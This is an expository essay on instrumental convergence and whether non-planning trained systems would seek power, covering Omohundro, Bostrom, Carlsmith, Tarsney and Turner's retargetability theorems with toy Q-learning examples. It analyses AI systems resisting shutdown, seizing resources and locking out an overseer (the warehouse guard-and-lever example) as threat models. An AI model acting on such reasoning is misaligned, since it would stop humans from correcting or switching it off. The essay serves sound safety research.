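# Power-seeking and instrumental convergence in systems that do not plan

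## The classical argument and what it means not to plan

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals. If it is right, two AI systems with unrelated final goals may still both gather resources and resist shutdown, and giving a system a harmless task does little to prevent this. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI rely on the thesis because it lets them predict the behaviour of a system whose goals nobody knows. Many of them call the predicted behaviour power-seeking, which means acting to reach states from which a system could achieve many different goals.

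The agent in the classical argument reasons from ends to means. Many trained AI systems do not obviously do this. Over millions of trials, a neural network may have learned to take, in each situation, whatever action was rewarded there before, and it may contain nothing that looks ahead. Whether such a system would also seek power depends on which steps of the argument assume that the agent looks ahead, and on what it means for a system not to.

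### From useful to pursued

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who held in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. His standing example is a chess robot. In the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that without very careful design such a robot would resist shutdown, try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, all for the sake of chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then named the thesis and gave it its usual wording. Combined with Omohundro's version, the argument of Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) is roughly as follows.

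1. The system has a final goal that reaches some way into the future.
2. For a wide range of such goals, and in a wide range of situations, success is more likely if the system keeps running, keeps its present goal, improves its reasoning and its technology, and holds more resources.
3. So these means are useful to the system, almost whatever its goal is.
4. The system can predict what would follow from having them or lacking them.
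5. The system chooses its actions by such predictions.
6. So the system will pursue these means, unless something outweighs them.

Steps 1 to 3 concern a goal and a world, and one could check them on paper without knowing anything about how the system works. Steps 4 and 5 concern the system's machinery, and the conclusion does not follow without them. Bostrom goes from the claim that these means raise the chances of success to the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, and he connects the two only with the word "implying". This is reasonable for the agents he had in mind, because he defined intelligence as something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which makes the machinery part of the definition. He added that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons.

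The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the two halves of the argument separate names. His convergent instrumental value thesis holds only that certain means are valuable for many ends, while the instrumental convergence thesis adds that superintelligent agents will in fact pursue them. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains what this addition assumes. Anyone who infers that an agent will take an action because it prefers the result has assumed that the agent can forecast the result. The gap between the two theses is easy to miss in ordinary speech. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarized his case by saying that if the goal is good chess, and a robot that is off plays no chess, then it "should" try to stay on. This describes a reason for the robot to stay on, and it predicts what the robot will do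 only if the robot responds to reasons of this kind.

Omohundro thought his argument assumed little. He said in the talk that he did not care whether a system consists of neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, since all of them face the same pressures. An agent with inconsistent preferences can waste resources. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. Competitors in a market or in nature exploit such faults, but they only exert pressure on the faults they are exploiting at the time. Omohundro argued that a system that examines its own structure will look for every possible vulnerability, until it behaves as a rational economic agent with an explicit utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is). In passing, he required that the system have "at least some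 ability to model the future effects of its actions". A system without that ability cannot begin this process by itself. It is subject only to outside pressures, and for an AI system the main one is training.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. Nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, for example; people file because they foresee what happens if they don't. The word better suits a system that foresees nothing. If such a system seeks power at all, it does so because of a tendency left by training, which is much more like a tug.

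### Planning as a stated condition

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2022) stated the argument's missing steps as explicit conditions. He limited his claim to systems with three properties: advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. It has strategic awareness if those models represent reasonably accurately what would result from gaining or keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. If some of such a system's planning serves a problematic objective, Carlsmith expects unintended power-seeking by default on at least some of the inputs the system could receive.

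The awareness condition excludes some systems that plan. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans, but it models only the Go board, so it cannot represent its own off switch. Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being turned off, needs a much broader model of the world than playing chess requires.

Carlsmith focused on planning rather than "trying" because people readily say that a thermostat is trying to keep a house warm, but are much less likely to say that it plans to. He counted AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero (a later DeepMind system that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves) as planners, and excluded thermostats, bottle caps and forest fires. He left open the cases of AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, and the language model GPT-3, because a system can produce long, flexible strategies whether or not it represents their consequences. His test doesn't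 require a particular algorithm. A system qualifies if it comes close enough to modelling outcomes and choosing between them that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it does so. He thought the line between a reflex, such as jerking a hand back from a hot stove, and a plan, such as booking a flight, blurs quickly, because all complex cognition consists of many simple "if-then" steps.

In a footnote he considered dropping planning from the argument altogether and restating instrumental convergence in terms of how a given kind of training can be expected to generalize to new situations. He was open to this, but he thought the argument was strongest when it relied on the expectation that something like planning will develop.

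Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, made the thesis precise for decision-theoretic agents. His agent moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of finitely many outcomes. From any point in the tree, each strategy it could adopt produces a lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes). The agent always heads for the part of the tree that contains the lottery with the highest expected utility under its utility function. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utility function at random, subject to three conditions: swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and indifference between all outcomes has probability zero.

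On this approach, power is the size of the set of lotteries an agent can reach. The strength of the result depends on which of several definitions of size applies.

| Position X gives more power than position Y when... | A random agent choosing between them... |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | is more likely to choose X, though not certain to |
| X extends Y's set of lotteries in every direction | chooses X with probability 1 |
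| X offers all that Y offers and more, after some relabelling of the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| X extends Y's set in every direction, after some relabelling | is more likely to choose X, though not certain to |

Survival fits the first row fairly well, if we grant that a surviving agent could always do nothing and so get whatever would have happened without it. But most real choices make some outcomes easier to reach and others harder, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents. Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent has two offers. The first lets it rule out one outcome and then draw evenly from the other three. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent, for whom one outcome is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1, gets 1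 from the first offer and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. We can't say which offer gives more power without knowing more about the agent's goals. Tarsney argues that the thesis does have predictive force for agents with a good chance at near-absolute power, since almost any goal makes that attractive. He also points out that an agent can have power in his sense without taking any from others. For example, if everyone in a group will defer to whoever first names a pizza topping, they all have absolute power over the pizza.

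Expected-utility maximization is in one way a weaker assumption than planning, because the proofs use only the agent's choices. A lookup table with the right move for every position would satisfy it as well as any reasoner. The assumption is also very strong in another way, because the agent must maximize expected utility in every possible decision tree, including trees unlike any it has met before. Tarsney calls the assumption substantive, and he doubts the common argument that optimization pressure weeds out every other kind of agent. For a trained system that does not plan, the question is how far its resemblance to a maximizer extends beyond the situations it was trained on.

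### A cart in a warehouse

Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, transitions and a reward function. The transitions give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to states or actions. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation the system observes. Training searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward over time. Later rewards are usually discounted, which means they are multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

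Suppose a cart starts at a junction. On the left is a closet with one shelf, A, and on the right is a hall with two shelves, B and C. One of the three shelves carries a reward of 1, and a run ends when the cart reaches a shelf, always on its second move. The hall is the more powerful position because turning right is the best choice for two of the three possible placements of the reward. It outranks the closet by the relabelling criterion in the third row of the table above, and any of Tarsney's random agents would choose it with probability 2/3.

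A planner with a map of the warehouse can run through the three routes before moving and pick the one that ends well. Model-free reinforcement learning supplies no map. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and adjusts an entry every time the cart takes that action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the cart's new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose the reward is on shelf C, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all entries at 0. The first time the cart reaches C, the entry for "go to C" in the hall rises to 0.5. The entry for "turn right" at the junction is still 0, because the hall had no value yet when the cart entered it. On the next such run, "turn right" rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Over many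 runs, the two entries approach 1 and 0.9. From then on, the cart chooses at the junction only by comparing the entries there, and it turns right because 0.9 is more than 0.

If the planner were told that the reward had moved to A, it would turn left on its next run. The cart with the table would keep turning right until enough runs without reward had lowered the number for that turn.

### What "does not plan" can mean

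In the simplest sense, a system that does not plan is one designed without a search algorithm. MuZero's programmers gave it a procedure for examining possible continuations before each move. The cart has no such procedure, and neither does a language model on its own, which generates text one token at a time.

But training can produce search that the designers did not build in. It adjusts a network toward whatever internal computation scores well, and looking ahead may score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses TreeQN, a Q-learning system whose designers built a tree search into the calculation of the Q-values. The paper suggests that an ordinary deep Q-network, which uses a neural network instead of the cart's table, could learn a similar algorithm if the network were expressive enough. A table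 cannot, since it only stores numbers. Establishing that a large network has not learned to search requires studying the network, and several groups have looked for learned search in this way.

When people say a language model does not plan, they often mean that it writes out no reasoning before it acts. This describes only the model's text, and Carlsmith noted that the outputs of a system like GPT-3 need not reveal whether something like planning went into them. By his definition, a model that writes an excellent business plan on request is also not planning unless it produces the plan in order to select actions that promote an objective of its own.

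Training can also make a system short-sighted by crediting each action only with the reward that immediately follows it, which in Q-learning means setting γ to 0. The cart's entry for "turn right" then stays at 0, since the hall itself contains no reward, and the cart never learns to prefer the hall. Short-sightedness depends on what training reinforces and has little to do with whether the system searches; a program could search at length for the action with the largest immediate reward. A system that does not search can also act for later rewards, and overlooking this is the more harmful mistake. With γ at 0.9, the cart predicts nothing when it acts, but its actions still serve a reward two moves away because training has passed the value back from shelf to hall to junction. Finding good answers during training, so that the system need not search for them at run time, is called amortized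 optimization.

A reactive policy is one that acts on its current input and memory without comparing predicted consequences. The definition excludes search, whether built in or learned, and written deliberation that does the same job. A reactive policy's behaviour can still have far-reaching effects.

### Optimizers and controllers

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it searches for nothing; the optimizer was the person who designed it. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which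 is the one an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, though a trivial one. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay on attributing goals to machines, describes a robot that destroys whatever shows up blue in its camera image and then moves on. An onlooker would think its goal was to reduce the amount of blue in the world. A machine with that goal would have a reason to guard its battery, but a routine of looking for blue and destroying it provides no such reason.

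This definition and Carlsmith's can classify the same system differently. Hubinger and colleagues define optimization by a system's internal structure, regardless of how it behaves, while Carlsmith's definition depends only on whether treating the system as a planner helps predict its behaviour. A purely reactive network that behaved like a planner over a wide enough range of situations would therefore meet his definition but not theirs.

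Structure matters because it affects how a system behaves in unfamiliar conditions. A mesa-optimizer computes its behaviour from its objective, so we should expect the behaviour to keep serving that objective when circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, though only as an analogy. Plants carry out heuristics produced by natural selection, while humans, who search for ways to get what they want, build computers, which are entirely novel from the standpoint of the process that produced humans. Hubinger and colleagues also concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent pursuit of an objective. If it is not necessary, reactive systems might pursue objectives coherently too.

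In *Selection vs Control*, a reply to Hubinger and colleagues, Abram Demski argues that their definition leaves out too much. He distinguishes two processes that people call optimization. A selection process can try many candidates, get feedback on each, and discard all but its final choice. A control process gets one path through the world, and every action along it counts. A thermostat is a simple controller, with a sensor, an actuator and a rule for correcting deviations, and it considers no alternatives. A chess program is also a controller, because it plays one actual game in which each move matters, but it chooses its moves by selection, examining many of them in its model of the game. Demski places plants and guided missiles between these two. A missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by formula. It then has a model and an objective but runs no search,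 so it falls outside the definition.

A mesa-controller is the trained counterpart, a learned system that steers its environment toward some result without an internal search. Demski thought such a system could be severely misaligned, though not through an explicitly planned betrayal. He was less sure that selection and control are two kinds of object. They may be two ways of analysing one object, from the inside and from the outside, and he ended the piece somewhat confused about this.

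### Three claims about power

The cart that turns right ends up in the room that gives it more power. How much this supports the classical argument depends on which of three claims is at issue.

Whether power is useful for a goal depends on the environment, here the floor plan, and the rewards. The hall leads to two of the three shelves whether or not anyone builds a cart.

The claim that training tends to produce power-seeking behaviour is about learning, and a single cart is weak evidence for it. This cart enters the hall because the reward was on C, and the same procedure would have taught it to avoid the hall if the reward had been on A. Showing a tendency requires either facts about the rewards and environments that developers actually use or a general property of the training procedure. One such property is being retargetable, which means that permuting the rewards moves the result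 from one set of outcomes to another.

A stronger claim is that a trained system will find new routes to power by itself. Suppose a guard now stands in the hall and switches the cart off on half of its runs, and a lever at the junction locks him out but takes one extra move to pull. A planner whose model includes the guard and the lever can compare the value of ignoring the lever (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45) with the value of pulling it (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), and pull the lever on first seeing it. The cart's table has no entry for the lever, so the cart turns right as before and the guard switches it off half the time. If training resumes and the cart pulls the lever by accident, the lever's value will rise and the cart will learn to lock out the guard, but it will have learned this from the reward. A neural network that has never encountered the lever is harder to predict, because unlike the table it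 will respond to the lever in some way, based on whatever the lever resembles. Finding out how it responds requires a transfer test, which checks whether a system uses a means to power that its training never rewarded.

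## The theorems on retargetable decision rules

A single cart cannot show a tendency, so we have to count how many of the possible rewards lead to the more powerful position. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published at NeurIPS in 2021) did this for agents that always act optimally. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli then found that the argument hardly needs optimality. It works about as well for an agent that minimizes its utility or picks an outcome at random. The argument therefore seems to apply to systems that do not plan, but how far it applies depends on how an agent gets from choosing an outcome to bringing it about.

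### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues treat a reward function as a goal, and they measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals. Let V*_R(s, γ) be the largest discounted sum of rewards that any policy can expect to collect from state s, if the reward function is R and the discount factor is γ. Then

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

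where E is the average over reward functions R drawn from a distribution D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over the reward for being there. The weights on the remaining rewards are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns their sum into a weighted average. Without that factor, the value would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

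In the warehouse, suppose the cart stays forever at whichever shelf it reaches, and each place has its own reward, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. From the closet the cart can reach only shelf A, so the closet's power is the average of one draw, or 1/2. From the hall the cart can go to the better of two shelves, so the hall's power is the average of the higher of two draws, or 2/3. A third shelf reachable from the hall would raise the hall's power to 3/4. These values are the same for any γ between 0 and 1.

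In a deterministic environment, an older measure called empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. The researcher has to choose n, and Turner and colleagues show a case in which the result depends on whether n is even. They also show two environments with equal empowerment, even though the agent can choose its intermediate and later states independently in only one of them. Their own measure ranks the two environments correctly.

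Even under this definition, a move to a state with less power can be more likely to be optimal. The paper includes a small environment in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The second move is optimal with probability 2/3, because passing through the state with more power is a detour for most reward functions. The definition alone therefore does not imply that optimal agents seek power, and proving this requires specifying the environments in which they do.

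### What most reward functions favour

The numbers above depend on D. If D always puts the only reward on shelf A, the closet has a power of 1 and the hall has a power of 0. If D rewards only the switched-off state, that state has the greatest power.

To get results that don't depend on such a choice, Turner and colleagues permute the rewards, assigning the same numbers to the states in a different order. All the versions of a reward function produced this way form its orbit. They call something true for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it holds for at least as many members as its opposite does. Because the condition covers every orbit, starting from an unusual reward function doesn't avoid the result. But the reward function that a developer actually uses may be in the minority within its orbit.

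The warehouse shows why most reward functions favour the action that leaves more options. Swapping the labels of the closet and the hall, and of shelves A and B, turns the route to A into the route to B. If a reward function makes left strictly better than right, swapping its rewards in the same way produces one that makes right strictly better than left. Each reward function that favours left is therefore matched by its own counterpart that favours right. Some reward functions that favour right have no such match, because the hall also has shelf C. Turner and colleagues prove the general version. If everything the agent could do after one action has a relabelled copy among the things it could do after another, and the agent can't reach the same states in some other way, then the second action is optimal for most reward functions. Under a similar condition, it also leads to more power for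 most distributions D.

Few environments are regular enough for this, because entire routes have to match. The requirement is weaker for agents that maximize only their long-run average reward (γ = 1), because only the places where an agent can end up have to match. The paper derives its result about shutdown from this weaker requirement. If an agent could remain forever in one state, and could also settle in at least two other such states, then most reward functions make it optimal not to settle in the first. The agent may still pass through that state, as a robot might stop in the middle of a room on its way somewhere else. But researchers usually model shutdown as a terminal state, which an agent can never leave, so the agent can avoid ending up there only by never entering it.

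One example is a position in the video game Pac-Man where going left runs into a ghost and ends the game, while the other directions leave thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore have an optimal policy that does not go left, even though most of them are very different from the usual score.

Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximize average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. The proof covers only finite environments that the agent observes completely. It also assumes that the agent already acts optimally, so it concerns how useful power is for achieving goals and does not cover training. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take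 over the world. The theorems alone do not justify this prediction, because they give all permutations of the rewards equal weight, while developers choose reward functions on purpose. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems do not establish instrumental convergence strongly enough to support a claim of existential risk.

### Six versions of one utility function

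In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) asked how much of this depends on optimal choice. They simplified Pac-Man to three outcomes: the ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. He must first stay alive to eat either fruit. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and a decision rule turns each assignment into a probability of death.

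| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Satisficer | Boltzmann chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.000 |

The maximizer picks the outcome with the highest utility, which is death under two of the six orders and survival under the other four. The minimizer picks the worst outcome, which is also death under two orders and survival under four, but not the same orders. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. It is equally likely to live or die under four orders and always lives under the other two. The Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility, so it usually picks the best outcome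 but sometimes picks a worse one.

Each of the four right-hand columns averages 1/3 because, over the six orders, each outcome gets each utility equally often. A rule that depends only on the utilities therefore can't favour or avoid the ghost overall. Choosing one of the three outcomes at random would also lead to death one time in three. Pac-Man tends to survive in this example because two of the three outcomes require it, and how cleverly he pursues his utility doesn't affect the average.

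### Retargetability and the counting proof

Turner and Tadepalli's general result concerns a rule that takes a parameter θ, which can be a utility function, a reward function or a number. The rule chooses an outcome from set A with probability p(A | θ) and from set B with probability p(B | θ). In Pac-Man, A contains only the ghost and B contains the two fruits. A value of θ "favours" the set that the rule is more likely to choose from, and favours neither if the probabilities are equal. As before, the orbit of θ consists of all its permuted versions, so the six rows of the table are one orbit.

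A rule is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. For the maximizer, swapping the utilities of ghost and cherry does this. With utilities listed in the order ghost, cherry, apple, (10, 5, 0) becomes (5, 10, 0), and (10, 0, 5) becomes (0, 10, 5). No permutation works in the other direction, because four settings favour survival and there are only two that favour death for them to turn into. If a rule is simply retargetable from A to B, at least as many settings in each orbit favour B as favour A.

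To get a stronger tendency, we need several permutations that do not duplicate each other's work. A rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, in each orbit, we can choose n permutations φ₁, ..., φₙ such that

1. each of them turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B,
2. the new settings are all permitted (somebody may have ruled out some parameters in advance), and
3. two different permutations never produce the same new setting, even if they start from different old ones.

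The paper's central theorem, Theorem 3.6, is that if a rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

The proof counts the settings in any one orbit. Applying φ₁ to all the settings in the orbit that favour A gives a new collection of the same size, since a permutation never turns two different settings into the same one. By conditions 1 and 2, everything in the new collection is a permitted setting that favours B. Repeating this with each of the other permutations gives n collections of settings that favour B, each as large as the original collection. By condition 3 they do not overlap, so together they contain n times as many settings as the original.

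For the maximizer in Pac-Man, the original collection is (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). Swapping ghost and cherry gives (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5), and swapping ghost and apple gives (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). The four results are all different, so the rule is 2-fold retargetable and the ratio is four to two.

The ratio fails without the third condition. Turner and Tadepalli construct a contrived rule that, translated into these utilities, favours death under (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10), and survival under the other three orders. From each setting that favours death, either of the two swaps leads to a setting that favours survival. But between them the swaps reach only three different settings, so three orders favour survival and three favour death.

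### Which rules the theorem covers

For rules that choose among outcomes, B needs to contain n copies of A, meaning that n different swaps each turn the options in A into options in B. The swaps must also leave the menu as a whole unchanged and must not disturb each other's copies. This is the same relabelling idea that Tarsney uses to compare sets of lotteries. Under these conditions, Turner and Tadepalli prove the n-to-1 tendency for

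- maximizers,
- minimizers, since minimizing a utility function is the same as maximizing its negative,
- Boltzmann choosers, however often they slip,
- satisficers, whatever their threshold,
- agents that draw some number of options at random and take the best of those, and
- quantilizers, which choose at random from some top fraction of the options, if all options are equally likely to begin with.

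The theorem extends the result to every rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options. Such a rule need not be sensible. For instance, an agent that always picks the outcome worth exactly 5 also dies under two of the six orders and survives under four. The theorem also proves the earlier paper's conjecture that if the options on the right contain 500 copies of the options on the left, then going right beats going left for at least 500 times as many reward functions as the reverse.

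Satisficers and quantilizers are on the list partly because researchers have considered them as safer designs, in the hope that an agent which stops at "good enough" won't take extreme measures. But if most of the good-enough outcomes require the agent to gain power first, choosing among them at random will usually require it too. The result for quantilizers assumes that every option starts out equally likely, which makes it less discouraging than it looks. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that this assumption could be relaxed as long as each option in B starts out at least as likely as each option in A. Neither the result nor the conjecture would cover a quantilizer whose starting probabilities are concentrated on options that need no power.

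The definition also counts a uniformly random choice of outcome as retargetable, though trivially. An agent that chooses each of the three Pac-Man outcomes with probability 1/3 survives with probability 2/3 under every setting. No setting makes death more likely than survival, so there is nothing to retarget. A retargetable rule doesn't have to use utilities either. Turner and Tadepalli describe one that takes a number from 1 to 6, goes to the ghost if the number is 1, and otherwise stays alive.

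The paper's example of a rule that is not retargetable is the "stubborn" rule, which goes to the ghost under every permutation of its parameter. The definition is not symmetric here, because a rule that always went to the cherry would count as retargetable from death to survival, again trivially. Whether a fixed response keeps options open therefore depends only on which response it is, and counting parameter settings adds no information.

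The requirement that the copies match exactly also rules out many cases. Suppose trying to reach the cherry had a one-in-ten chance of ending at the ghost. Swapping labels would no longer map the menu onto itself, so the theorem would not apply, although most people would still expect Pac-Man to avoid the ghost. Turner and Tadepalli also did not see how to apply their result to partially observable environments with infinitely many states, which an agent in the real world arguably faces.

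### Choosing outcomes and choosing actions

In the simplified Pac-Man, a rule that chooses "cherry" gets the cherry, whereas a player of the real game chooses only the next direction of the joystick. This difference determines whether a retargetable rule keeps its options open.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player has five actions at the start: up, down, left, right and jump. Down descends a ladder. Suppose that any other first action kills the player, and that a decision rule picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Five different rewards can be assigned to the five actions in 120 ways. In 96 of these, the highest reward goes to an action other than down, so the player dies under four fifths of the permutations.

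This is consistent with the theorem. The rule is 4-fold retargetable from the set containing only "down" to the set of the other four actions, all of which are deadly. Those four actions lead to fewer outcomes than "down" does. A simple learner that first tries the actions and then keeps choosing whichever gave the highest reward has the same four-to-one tendency towards the larger set of actions. But if we assign rewards to the places where the player can end up, the earlier results about optimal policies apply, and most reward functions make it optimal to go down the ladder and live.

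Turner and Tadepalli then consider what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room than if he has stayed, because there are more possible rooms, items and scores. Suppose a rule picks the final screen with the highest reward. If there are n times as many final screens that require leaving as screens that don't, then each orbit contains at least n times as many reward functions that lead the rule to leave as reward functions that lead it to stay. A rule that picks a reachable final screen at random, and then plays to produce it, also leaves the room with high probability.

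That last rule chooses an outcome at random, rather than each action along the way. The paper notes in a footnote that driving to a randomly chosen destination is different from turning a steering wheel at random. Somebody driving to a random address has to keep the car on the road, stop for fuel and avoid accidents, almost whatever the address is, while somebody turning the wheel at random soon goes off the road.

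A player who chooses among outcomes can survive far more often than one who chooses among actions. Suppose a player must pass three points in a row to reach any of nine rooms, and only one of five actions at each point avoids death. Counting death, there are ten possible outcomes. If the player picks one of the ten at random and steers to it, he survives nine times out of ten. If he picks each action at random, he survives once in 125 attempts on average. Picking the action with the highest immediate reward does no better on average, if we permute the rewards separately at each point.

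Turner and colleagues had already noted a case of this. When γ is 0, an optimal policy maximizes only the reward of the next state. If all states draw their rewards independently from the same distribution, two neighbouring states are equally likely to be the better choice, however many options each one leads to. The short-sighted cart that never learned to prefer the hall is an example.

Turner and Tadepalli list retargetability over actions as one of the situations their concern about power does not cover. They call it less concerning but also less useful in practice. This seems right, because people mostly want AI systems to achieve results that take time, such as a clean room, and would have little use for a robot if they could only redirect its next movement.

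### The link from action to outcome

Each rule that keeps options open in these examples has two parts. The first selects an outcome, and the theorems allow almost any method of selection. The second finds actions that produce the outcome, and in these examples it always succeeds. For the random rule in *Montezuma's Revenge*, Turner and Tadepalli assume that the agent follows some policy that leads to the chosen screen. For the maximizer, they note that exhaustive search would work, which with five actions and 1,000 steps means checking 5¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences.

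The proof does not require such a search or any other kind of planning. It uses only the probabilities of ending up in A or in B, and how permuting the parameter changes them. The process in between can be anything, including a purely reactive policy, as long as moving rewards from one distant outcome to another changes the agent's present actions so that it reaches the new one.

The cart with the table of numbers can meet this requirement without planning, but whether it does depends on what we permute. If we swap its two entries at the junction, the cart turns right half the time, like the greedy player choosing among immediate actions. If we put the reward on each of the three shelves in turn and retrain the cart each time, it turns right in two cases out of three. In both experiments, the cart chooses by comparing its two entries at the junction. In the second, training has carried the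 value of the shelves back to those entries, so comparing two immediate actions amounts to choosing among three outcomes.

In Krakovna and Kramar's version of the theorem, from *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), the agent chooses between sets of actions at a given state, while the rewards of all states in the environment are permuted. The theorem can therefore cover a purely reactive system, but only if the system's actions respond in the right way to rewards at other states.

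This also limits what we can infer about new routes to power. If the cart never encounters the lever that locks out the guard, retraining it with the reward on different shelves won't connect the lever to any shelf, no matter how often we do it.

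## When the theorems apply to a trained policy

After training, the cart's table no longer changes, so the cart turns right wherever the reward is, much as the rule in the Pac-Man example sends Pac-Man to the ghost under every permutation. But the procedure that filled in the table did respond to the reward. Turner and Tadepalli therefore treat retargetability as a property of the training process, and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces.

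On their account, a training process takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and yields a probability distribution over policies, because chance events in training can lead to different results. Each policy, started in a given state, yields a probability distribution over what happens next. Combining these distributions gives p(A | θ), the probability that training with θ produces a policy that ends up in A. Theorem 3.6 applies to this probability as it does to any other. A trained policy seeks power if its actions lead to states of high power, where power is measured as average success. Neither definition depends on how the policy selects its actions, so even a policy that is a table of numbers can seek power.

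Turner found a condition on training that is sufficient to produce the tendency. Suppose the outcomes in B contain copies of the outcomes in A. If training with some reward function leads to A with a certain probability, then training with the swapped rewards must lead to A's copy in B with at least that probability. In other words, the copy must be at least as easy to learn as the original. Researchers can test this in a simulator. For example, if they reward a simulated robot for moving right and then train with the reward reversed, they should get a robot that moves left about as reliably. If the trained robots don't follow the change in reward, the retargetability of their training can't explain any instrumental convergence they show.

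### Q-learning with three actions and with a trillion

In Turner's example, an agent can go up to some candy, right to a chocolate bar, or down to hug a friend, and each of these ends the run. One of the three gives a reward of 1 and the other two give 0. The agent learns by Q-learning over 100 runs, and every entry in its table of action values starts at −100. On most runs it takes the action with the highest entry, but with probability ε it picks an action at random.

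Suppose the reward is on the hug, ε is 0.3, and the learning rate is 1, so that each update sets an entry to the reward the action just brought. The agent will learn to go down if it tries that action at least once in the 100 runs. On the first run the entries are equal, so it picks another action with probability 2/3. After that, the actions it has tried stand at 0 and "down" still stands at −100, so it goes down only when it picks that action at random, which has a probability of 1/10 on each run. The probability that it never goes down is 2/3 × 0.9⁹⁹, or about 2 in 100,000.

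The calculation is the same wherever we put the reward, because the learner explores all three actions in the same way. Two of the three placements lead it to chocolate or the hug, and one leads it to candy. The theorem's two-to-one tendency therefore appears in a policy that consists of three numbers and a rule for picking the largest.

Turner then supposes there are a trillion actions. Two of them lead to the chocolate, and the rest divide evenly between the candy and the hug. Even if the agent spends all 100 runs on random actions, its chance of finding the chocolate is about 100 × 2/10¹², or 2 in 10 billion.

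| Reward on | Three actions: policy almost always goes to | A trillion actions: policy almost always goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Candy | candy | candy |
| Chocolate | chocolate | candy or hug, equally often |
| Hug | hug | hug |

Swapping the rewards for candy and chocolate no longer swaps the results, so the training fails Turner's condition. This matters for power-seeking when the rare actions open up more options. If those actions led to a thousand further outcomes instead of one chocolate bar, an optimal agent would take one of the actions for nearly every placement of the reward, but this learner would almost never do so.

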